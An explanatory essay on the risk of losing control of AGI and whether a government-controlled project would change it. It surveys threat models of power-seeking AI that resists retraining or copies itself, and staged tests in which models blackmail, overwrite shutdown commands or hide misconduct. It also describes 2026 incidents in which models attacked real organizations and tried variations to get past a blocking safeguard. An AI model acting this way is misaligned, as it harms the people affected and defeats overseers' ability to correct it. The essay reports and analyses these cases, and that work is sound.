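# Loss of control over AGI, and whether a government-controlled project would reduce the risk

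## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does essentially all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and some people think that a democratic government should lead or run the work. Their simplest argument is that somebody will build AGI, and whoever does so first may gain enormous military and economic power, so it should be a democracy. The simplest reply is that the democracy may not be able to control the AGI it builds, and a system that nobody can control would serve neither the democracy nor its rivals.

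The two sides disagree about how likely a developer in a hurry is to keep control of AGI, and about whether waiting is too dangerous. The same person often worries about both China and AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls it essential to stop autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world, and also warns that uncontrolled AI could endanger humanity "regardless of whether it is built in the US or elsewhere". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposes the race to build AGI, points out in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that its best-known advocates accept that smarter-than-human machines could take over, but expect to stay in control themselves.

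### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary. Tegmark takes his from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind: AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the safety plan of what is now Google DeepMind, set a more exact bar, a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is a further step: AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, which is a different sense.)

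The further step matters because the military half of "better us than them" rests mostly on superintelligence, even when people making the argument say "AGI". The argument for racing assumes a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat every other state, even those with nuclear deterrents. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that military capability would have to leap so quickly that rivals could neither catch up nor interfere in time, and that the new system would have to undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If capability rose gradually, other states could run their own projects and keep roughly level. With AGI, a country might pull ahead by spreading the technology through its economy, and developing it first might matter much less.

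Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, which is bad but not by itself a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the research on AI risks, gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user. Nobody had intended that, but the developer could still change the chatbot or switch it off. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines it as systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible.

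Others define loss of control differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior, which might include a good deal of ordinary misbehavior. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could make people lose control even if no AI gained it. Loss of control can also be slow and "passive", with people handing over one important decision after another because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing the same. This could happen in a ministry as easily as in a company. The argument over national AGI projects is mainly about the "active" kind, in which systems evade or oppose human oversight. A probability of "loss of control" means little unless it specifies which kind it covers.

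Misuse is a different problem from loss of control. If an owner sets a guard dog on a neighbor, the dog is obeying, and the remedy is to stop the owner. If the dog has slipped its lead and ignores every call, it is out of control, and the neighbor is no safer because it belongs to a police officer.

Shah and colleagues make much the same distinction by asking whether the adversary is the user or the AI. They define misuse as users causing harm against the developer's intent, which suits a company with customers. But in a government project, the developer and the most powerful user may be the same institution. Under this definition, a state that turned its own AGI on its citizens would not be misusing it. A definition that fits both cases is harm that people, including the developer, cause with an AI system that does what they tell it.

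In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) hold that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully follows its operator will also follow a bad one. They think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid this tradeoff. Still, a government that solved alignment would answer the objection about uncontrolled systems but face another about who gives those systems their orders.

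### Degrees of government control

People use "nationalization" loosely, for almost anything between a testing requirement and the seizure of a company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, treats formal seizure as the outer edge of a continuum. The more useful questions are who holds a model, who decides on its release and who may use it. The main degrees look roughly like this:

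| Form of control | What the state can do | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and licensing | See test results; refuse a training run or a release, or attach conditions | What to build and how |
| Contracts | Pay for the systems it wants and run them in secure facilities | Whether to accept, and all other work |
| Compulsory orders | Put government work first and direct scarce chips to it | Whatever the remaining capacity allows |
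| Equity stake | Vote as a shareholder, or veto if the shares carry that right | Nearly everything if the stake is small |
| Single state-run project | Decide what to train, when to stop and who uses the result | Little or nothing at the frontier |

The rows are not strictly ordered by how much control the government has. A small shareholding may give it less control than a license would, while compulsory orders could give it nearly full control without a change of ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how this could happen under the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defense. The Act also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A president might therefore direct so much computing power to one project that nobody outside it could train a leading model. The companies would remain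 private, but the effect would be close to nationalization. Whether this would work is open to dispute, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Even keen advocates of a state project leave its legal form open. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will end up in charge, but adds that this need not look like literal nationalization. It might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of the government, the cloud providers and the AI labs, with the labs merging more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

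A project is government-controlled if a state makes the main decisions about training and use, regardless of who owns it. Licensing alone does not give a state this control, since the state can refuse proposals but the companies choose what to propose. Centralization, which means merging a country's or an alliance's leading efforts into one, is a separate choice. A government could direct three competing labs without merging any of them.

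The same imprecision distorts descriptions of China. The Chinese government can steer AI companies through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned firms. The Cairo Review argues that the government therefore has less need to seize a lab, and that in a clumsy takeover it could lose the researchers who made the lab valuable. On this account, the "them" in the slogan was, in mid-2026, private companies under heavy state guidance, not a state laboratory.

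### Three comparisons

The slogan "better us than them" compares a democratic government with a rival state. In most of the literature, these are the United States and China. A government AGI project can also be compared with private companies building AGI, and with not building it at all or delaying it.

Even if everyone would rather the US than China controlled AGI, that does not settle whether the US government or an American company should train it, or whether to train it next year at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any AGI trained next year has a one-in-five chance of escaping control, whoever trains it. The preference for the US then matters in only four cases out of five, because in the fifth nobody controls the system. It also gives no reason to choose the government over an American company, since either would beat China by finishing first. Whether to train next year depends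 on how much a delay would reduce the one-in-five risk, and on whether China would delay too. American restraint could be very valuable if China also waited, but if China went ahead regardless, the risk would still be one in five and Beijing would control the AGI in the other four cases.

Some arguments connect the comparisons, but each needs its own support. The most important concerns theft. Aschenbrenner argues that private labs cannot protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from Chinese intelligence. If he is right, a company has no real lead over China, and the case against China becomes a case for government security. That claim needs evidence about security, which a dislike of the Chinese government does not provide.

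Government control could also change the one-in-five chance itself, which the example assumes is the same for every developer. A government with a comfortable lead might use some of it to work on safety and so lower the chance, while a secret project under orders to win might raise it. Most of what is worth arguing about in government control is which of these is more likely.

People compare a government project with different alternatives, and often with more than one. Aschenbrenner prefers it to both private labs and rival states, though he concedes that perhaps nobody is up to the task. He hardly treats not building AGI as an option, since he regards the project as inevitable. Tegmark starts with the option of not building. He would hold back AGI until someone can show that it is controllable, while continuing to develop "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals.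 A third group opposes the state project in particular. Fortune (2025) reported that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued against the United States pursuing AGI through a government-backed Manhattan Project, and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead.

### Where the argument came from

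The debate took its present shape in 2024. Aschenbrenner's essays appeared in June. In October, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. Tegmark replied the same month that this was a "suicide race", which both sides would lose if either finished.

The idea then reached Congress through the *2024 Report to Congress*, dated November 19, 2024, from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises lawmakers on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members voted to approve the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The report defined AGI as systems as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains, but added that they would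 surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which describes something close to superintelligence.

The recommendation is more modest than its name suggests. The two specific actions it lists are multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX Rating", a defense priority that moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Neither action requires the government to own or run a lab, and neither addresses how to keep control of the resulting system. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two of the commissioners that February, described a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China and little intention in Washington to regulate AI. A race to superintelligence was not official policy when the recommendation came out. Katzke and Futerman judged in December 2024 that the dominant view was still that the United States should keep a general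 technological advantage, a different aim that does not require such a race.

Two years later the question is much less hypothetical. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the capabilities that loss of control would require, but judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough. It also noted that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. The strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. The US government has become more involved with American labs, through a voluntary arrangement for early access to new models and, in June 2026, a temporary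 restriction on one of Anthropic's models. The Cairo Review found that the June dispute had shown that nobody had settled whether the developer, the cloud provider or the government decides when a model is safe enough to release.

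## How could people lose control of an AI system?

The case for expecting a loss of control has four steps. A system ends up with a goal that its developers did not intend, and that goal gives it a reason to resist correction. The developers release the system without noticing the problem, and by the time they notice, the system is too capable for them to stop. None of these steps requires the system to be conscious or hostile.

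### How training could produce the wrong goal

Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming goals into them directly. They train a large neural network to predict text and other data, then adjust it with reinforcement learning, scoring its behavior and changing its weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume that developers will build AGI this way, with scores that reflect the judgments of human raters. If a company wants an honest assistant, its raters give high scores to answers that look honest to them. Training then strengthens whatever produces those answers, which could be honesty or skill at sounding honest. The company can observe the assistant's behavior, but nobody can yet determine its goals by examining its weights.

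Sometimes the scores reward the wrong thing. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to train a system to grab a ball with a claw, using the judgments of people who watched through a camera. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the raters rewarded it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a system had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go, and it learned to stand the red brick on end and drop it.

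These failures are harmless and easy to spot, but similar ones would be harder to spot in work that the raters could not easily check. A system rewarded for new scientific findings might score best by falsifying data, and the raters might have to repeat the experiments to find out.

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its training is scored correctly. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a game in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so an agent that picked up every key scored well. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Collecting keys and opening boxes had required nearly the same behavior in training, so good scores were not evidence of which goal the agent had learned.

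The agent was good at collecting keys, so this is different from incompetence. More skill would have made it collect them faster. It is less clear whether large AI models have goals in this sense. Ngo and colleagues count a system as having a goal if it consistently chooses its actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. They found evidence that neural networks can have the necessary elements, but said it was an open question to what extent they do.

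### Why a wrong goal might resist correction

The argument that an AI agent with the wrong goal could escape human control relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Imagine an agent that runs a delivery network and has learned to put on-time delivery above everything else. Its operators notice that the drivers are exhausted, and they schedule a retraining. The retraining would make the agent accept late parcels, which is a bad outcome according to its current goal. If the agent can predict this, it has a reason to delay the retraining. It also has a reason to seek a bigger budget, and perhaps to keep a copy of itself on a server that the operators don't know about.

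In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compares this with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it doesn't obstruct the people cleaning it up, as an agent with a reason to protect its goal might.

The system would also have a reason to behave well during testing. To do this deliberately, it would need situational awareness, which means usable knowledge that it is an AI system, of how its developers train it, and of which behavior they are looking for. Simpler forms of this behavior require no understanding. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which digital organisms, small programs that reproduce and mutate, evolved to recognize when researchers were evaluating them. They stopped the unwanted behavior during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. Training an AI system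 could have a similar effect. When developers penalize the misbehavior they catch, the system may learn to behave better or only to misbehave less visibly, and the developers may be unable to tell which has happened.

Carlsmith is unsure how common deliberate pretence would be. A system would have to care about what happened after its release, gain enough from being released, and fool people who were watching for pretence. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in systems that are not actively deceiving anyone.

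In the final step, correction comes too late. A deployed system might earn money, pay people to do things for it, break into other computers or copy itself. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many back-up copies that people could not destroy them all without something as drastic as shutting down the internet. Alternatively, a system might keep behaving well for years because open defiance was not yet worth the risk.

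Carlsmith does not think that such a system would necessarily succeed. He finds it plausible that smaller disasters would come first, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that people would contain them and respond with recalls, laws and treaties. Nuclear accidents similarly led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, has much less faith in warnings. He points out that the world has not managed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even though only a handful of academics defend it, whereas AI has enormous businesses behind it. Carlsmith replied that if an AI system killed 50 million people, he could readily imagine research bans and threats of war. Soares agreed that this might happen, but doubted that any system would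 be capable of killing that many people without being capable of doing more.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. The premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they accurately represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

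| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
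| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1%, which matches the "~5%" in the report. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, so it is unclear which premises he had changed his mind about.

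Only the two 40% figures are low enough to double, and doubling either one doubles the total. If the chance that alignment is much harder goes from 40% to 80%, the total goes from about 5% to about 10%. If the chance of full disempowerment doubles as well, the total reaches about 21%. The 65% and 80% in the top two rows date from 2021 and now seem low for a deadline of 2070. AI agents are not yet APS systems, but they can already do long software tasks on their own, and companies are competing to build better ones. With both figures at 100% and Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the total is 9.9%.

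He presented the number as a rough estimate. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also noted that the people he talks to most about AI risk tend to be worried about it.

Soares objects to this method of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. If people break a claim into steps and try to sound reasonably uncertain about each, they will put each one at around 50%. Three steps then give 1 in 8 and six give 1 in 64, even though the claim is the same. The steps are also likely to be connected. A world that has already deployed power-seeking systems and suffered a trillion dollars of damage is probably not good at handling them, so the probability of the next step should be high. People tend not to raise the probabilities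 of later steps enough. Soares noticed this in his own estimates, which came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

Carlsmith answers that some claims do require several separate things to happen. In his example, multiplying small probabilities is the right way to estimate the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe has at least two or three separate parts: the AI has to arrive, aligning it has to be hard, and people have to fail. His three-premise version (65%, 35% and 20%) also comes to about 5%, but the agreement is a weak check because he had tried to keep the versions consistent with one another.

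Soares is probably right about the direction of the bias, but that doesn't establish its size. His total is about 13 times Carlsmith's on the same six premises, and two of those premises account for a factor of more than five. Soares put the chance that alignment is much harder at 90% and the chance that the damage grows into full disempowerment at 95%, while Carlsmith put both at 40%. The choice between 5% and 69% therefore depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how well the world would respond to its failures.

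### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Much of the argument depends on the claim that agents with many different goals would all have reason to gain power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove a version of it. They use a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A state gives the agent power if, averaged over many possible sets of rewards, it could do well from there:

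POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the total reward the agent would collect by acting perfectly from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s, which is subtracted because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. E is the average over possible rewards, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite.

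Suppose that every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down is stuck in one state forever, with an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose one of two states and stay there gets the higher of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10, so having more options gives an agent more power to get reward.

The theorems then show that perfect agents tend to keep more options open. Suppose an agent could end up in one of three places, shutdown, room A or room B, which have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward will go to the place with a reward of 3. Shutdown has that reward in only two of the six possible orders, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With thousands of places to end up, it avoids shutdown in almost every order. Turner and colleagues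 illustrate this with Pac-Man. A player caught by the ghosts is left with a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Perfect players therefore tend to avoid the ghosts, even if their rewards have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

This answers people who think that worries about power-seeking come only from imagining AI systems as human, since the proof does not depend on fear or ambition. However, it covers only perfect agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend it to a range of imperfect ways of making decisions. Neither version shows which goals training will produce. The theorem counts the ways of shuffling rewards between states, but developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that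 designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they add that this may be hard. Their claim that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others matters most here, but they offer it only as a conjecture.

Thorstad shows how much the argument depends on counting states by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland now has the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there and stay. If that is right, the danger has an easy fix. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to whether an agent would accept being shut down. He also points out that something can be useful without being worth getting by any means, as with money, which would help most people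 although very few rob banks to get it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a superintelligent agent would probably do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would tend to prefer leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. For example, if the agent only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay it. Gallow concludes that the tendencies he does find "at best weakly support" the view that catastrophe is likely. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second tendency, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

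Gallow and Turner disagree less than they seem to. Both find a tendency to keep options open, but they differ on how much follows from it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between them. He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim often predicts little, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

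That exception applies to the systems that the argument for racing is about. An agent with modest abilities and a small task may have no use for more power, but a national project would be trying to build a system that could defeat every other state's military, and such a system would have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Losing control without a sudden takeover

People could also lose control if AI development became too fast for them to follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers need three months to examine a new model and a year to build one. They have time to find a fault and fix it. If AI systems then do most of the research and a new model appears every month, three newer models will exist by the time the developers finish examining one, and AI systems with the same fault may have helped design the newest. The developers could use AI to examine AI, but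 they would have to trust the AI that does the examining. Carlsmith gives automated development as one reason why frontier capabilities might grow very rapidly, and warns that people would then have less experience of smaller failures before the large ones. A lead of a few months could also become a very large lead in ability, including for a misaligned system. He considers both the likelihood and the speed of such growth very open questions.

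A gradual handover of control does not require fast AI progress. Imagine a tax authority that lets an AI system suggest which companies to audit. The suggestions are good, so officials stop checking most of them. Later the system also drafts the audit rules, and companies use their own AI systems to respond. After fifteen years, the officials who knew how to do the work have retired, and nobody can explain why the rules are as they are. Each step was sensible at the time. A minister who wanted to return the work to officials would have to run the tax system without working tools or trained staff, and would probably postpone the change.

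People could lose control this way even if the system isn't misaligned, although the process could also help a misaligned one. Carlsmith notes that a system could gain much of its power peacefully, by providing valuable goods and services, and that people might be unwilling to accept the losses involved in taking that power back. Competition makes this worse, because anyone who keeps a person in charge of each decision may be slower than a rival who doesn't.

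People can depend on AI systems without losing control of them, just as modern countries depend on electricity but still control their power grids. Dependence becomes loss of control only if the systems start to act against what people intend and nobody can correct them. Gradually increasing dependence makes correction difficult, which is a serious problem, but showing that correction would be impossible requires a further argument.

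### Which steps depend on who runs the project

People could lose control of an AI system in the same technical ways whether a government or a company ran the project. A robot claw held between a camera and a ball, so that it appears to grasp the ball, would fool a civil servant as easily as a company's rater. A government would be no better able to tell from training scores which of two goals a system had learned if both led to the same behavior. Any reason an agent had to avoid retraining would also apply no matter who ordered it.

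The people in charge decide how long to spend looking for a wrong goal, whether to release a system they still have doubts about, and what to connect it to. They also decide how much of the research to hand over to AI, whether to keep enough trained staff to take decisions back, and what to do after the first serious failure. In Carlsmith's version of the argument, these choices mostly affect the premises that deployed systems would cause great damage (65%) and that the damage would grow into disempowerment (40%). To illustrate with invented numbers, his total would fall from 5.1% to 2.7% if more careful management cut these to 45% and 30%, and rise to 8.7% if haste raised them to 80% and 55%. His premises cover every developer in the world, so one careful government could not achieve all of that reduction alone, and a single careless developer might still cause the catastrophe.

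The causal argument does not show whether a government would be a careful manager or a hasty one. Katzke and Futerman expect a government to be hasty if it is racing, because competition would push it to finish before adequate control measures were ready. They also think the risk of losing control is, in theory, highest when capabilities grow as fast as a decisive military advantage would require.

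## What does the evidence show so far?

Most of the argument for expecting a loss of control predates the systems it concerns, so for years its supporters had to rely on game-playing agents, theorems and thought experiments. Researchers have since seen capable AI agents misbehave, first in staged tests and then, in 2026, in accidents on the real internet. The accidents are better evidence because nobody designed them to produce bad behavior.

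### Staged tests

The best-known test comes from a study of "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic released in 2025. Researchers asked a model to play an AI assistant at a fictional company and gave it a goal, along with company emails showing that an employee might block the goal and was having an affair. Some models resorted to blackmail. In a follow-up, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that models from across the industry sometimes took such actions, for example to avoid shutdown. Anthropic's summary of the follow-up, which has the same title, puts the blackmail rate as high as 96% for Claude Opus 4, part of the company's most advanced model family at the time.

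In other experiments, researchers similarly gave a model a goal, put an obstacle in its way, and left open a way around it that most people would consider wrong. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews many of these experiments. In one, a model managing a stock portfolio received an insider tip while its manager was pressing for better results, and it sometimes hid its use of the tip when it reported back. In another, models solving math problems received an instruction to shut down, and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command even though the researchers had explicitly told them not to. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a much stronger program.

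The blackmail test was partly meant to persuade. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people", policymakers in particular. This is a reason to look closely at how the researchers got the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### The comparison with talking apes

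Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They take the risk seriously, but after looking closely at research on AI "scheming", they argue that it repeats the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", she seemed to have invented a new phrase. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. Funding for the field collapsed after he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

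Some of the evidence for scheming is anecdotal. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and that a researcher did the browsing because the model could not. Other studies lack a proper comparison. In work on "sandbagging", where a model hides what it can do, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and the models did so, as an obedient model also would.

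The most serious criticism concerns what the tests measure. A model that receives two conflicting instructions has to break one of them. If it is told to finish the task at all costs and also to shut down, breaking the second instruction looks like self-preservation, though the same inconsistency would seem unremarkable if the instructions were about which of two desserts to recommend. The blackmail scenario also ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as its designers acknowledged in their supplementary material. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model in such a scenario to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, which is not evidence of how the actor would behave outside the theater.

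This is a strong objection to reading 96% as a forecast, because the figure comes from one model in one scenario and tells us very little about how often an AI assistant would blackmail someone in a real office. It is a weaker objection to the claim that models are capable of such behavior. An employer would want to know that an assistant could turn to blackmail under pressure, even if the pressure was unusual. The theater comparison also assumes that a model can tell a test from real use, and the events of 2026 gave reason to doubt that.

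### The intrusions of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

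The Anthropic cases are the best documented. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a much longer analysis that Anthropic published in September, added a fourth incident. All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise gave Claude a fictional scenario, a target machine and secret information to retrieve from it. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because someone had misconfigured the environment. The instructions did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

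| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then entered a real security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Gained access to an unrelated outside system | Concluded that the internet was a replica, and stopped when it noticed its mistake |
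| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records | Recognized that the company was real, but assumed that it was a permitted target |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet examined this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the company inferred that Claude had attacked real targets by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on Claude's own account. Summerfield and colleagues had warned about a similar error, although here the researchers inferred an innocent state of mind from the model's words.

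Anthropic changed its view after a fuller investigation. Its researchers read the models' written reasoning more closely, looked at their internal activity and ran experiments. In one experiment, they restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but carried on in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that they were looking at a real system. Something about being hours into the task seems to have pushed the model toward the conclusion that let it continue.

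These reruns provide the kind of comparison the earlier tests often lacked. They also show a limit of the theater analogy, because even if an AI agent treats the real world as a stage, any damage it does is still real. Fifteen systems installed the malicious package before the library removed it.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and internal work, and found no incidents as serious beyond these four. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had no opportunity to do the same thing. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and another newer model, Claude Opus 5. The count of four incidents is therefore better evidence of how seldom the circumstances arose than of how the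 models behave when they do.

In August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. This incident did not depend on a misconfiguration, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

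### Recklessness and bids for power

Anthropic judged that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and they kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm. The company calls the second fault recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal their actions.

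The case for expecting a loss of control is mainly about a system that protects its own goal from correction. Such a system resembles a courier who took the job in order to steal the van. He has a reason to behave well while the manager is watching, and he will look for ways around clear rules, a speed limiter and dismissal. The manager can use those measures to deal with a courier who runs red lights to deliver a parcel on time, because that courier is dangerous but has no further plans after the delivery.

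In the Anthropic incidents, the models seem to have been reckless in carrying out their tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to go ahead with its attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized. The internal research model stopped on its own, though Anthropic thinks this was partly luck, because it continued in most reruns. Neither model behaved as though it had a hidden aim that a correction would block.

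The distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because a reckless agent can also come into conflict with the people overseeing it. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for something it needed, and found a free alternative when that failed. This was very small-scale instrumental reasoning in service of a task that people had set. Anthropic also tested what would have happened if one of its automatic safeguards had blocked the model's actions. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block with simple variations, which the safeguard also blocked. It didn't need to value its own survival to do this, because the block was an obstacle to completing its task. A more capable agent with the same habit might get past the safeguard.

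The finding of no concealment applies only to the four incidents, not to all recent cases. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the unwanted behavior of Claude and other AI systems.

### How much training helps

The evidence that training can fix these problems is better than the incidents alone suggest. Anthropic reports in its summary that since Claude Haiku 4.5, its models have never resorted to blackmail on the test that Opus 4 often failed. Kutasov and colleagues studied how this happened and found that their training improved behavior most when it taught models why some actions were wrong. In one comparison described in Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from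 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included cut it to 3%.

A model can also learn to pass a test without improving elsewhere, so its behavior outside the test matters more. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios similar to the blackmail test improved its score, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test, improved the score as much with about 3 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 85 million. This is evidence that good behavior can spread from one kind of situation to another.

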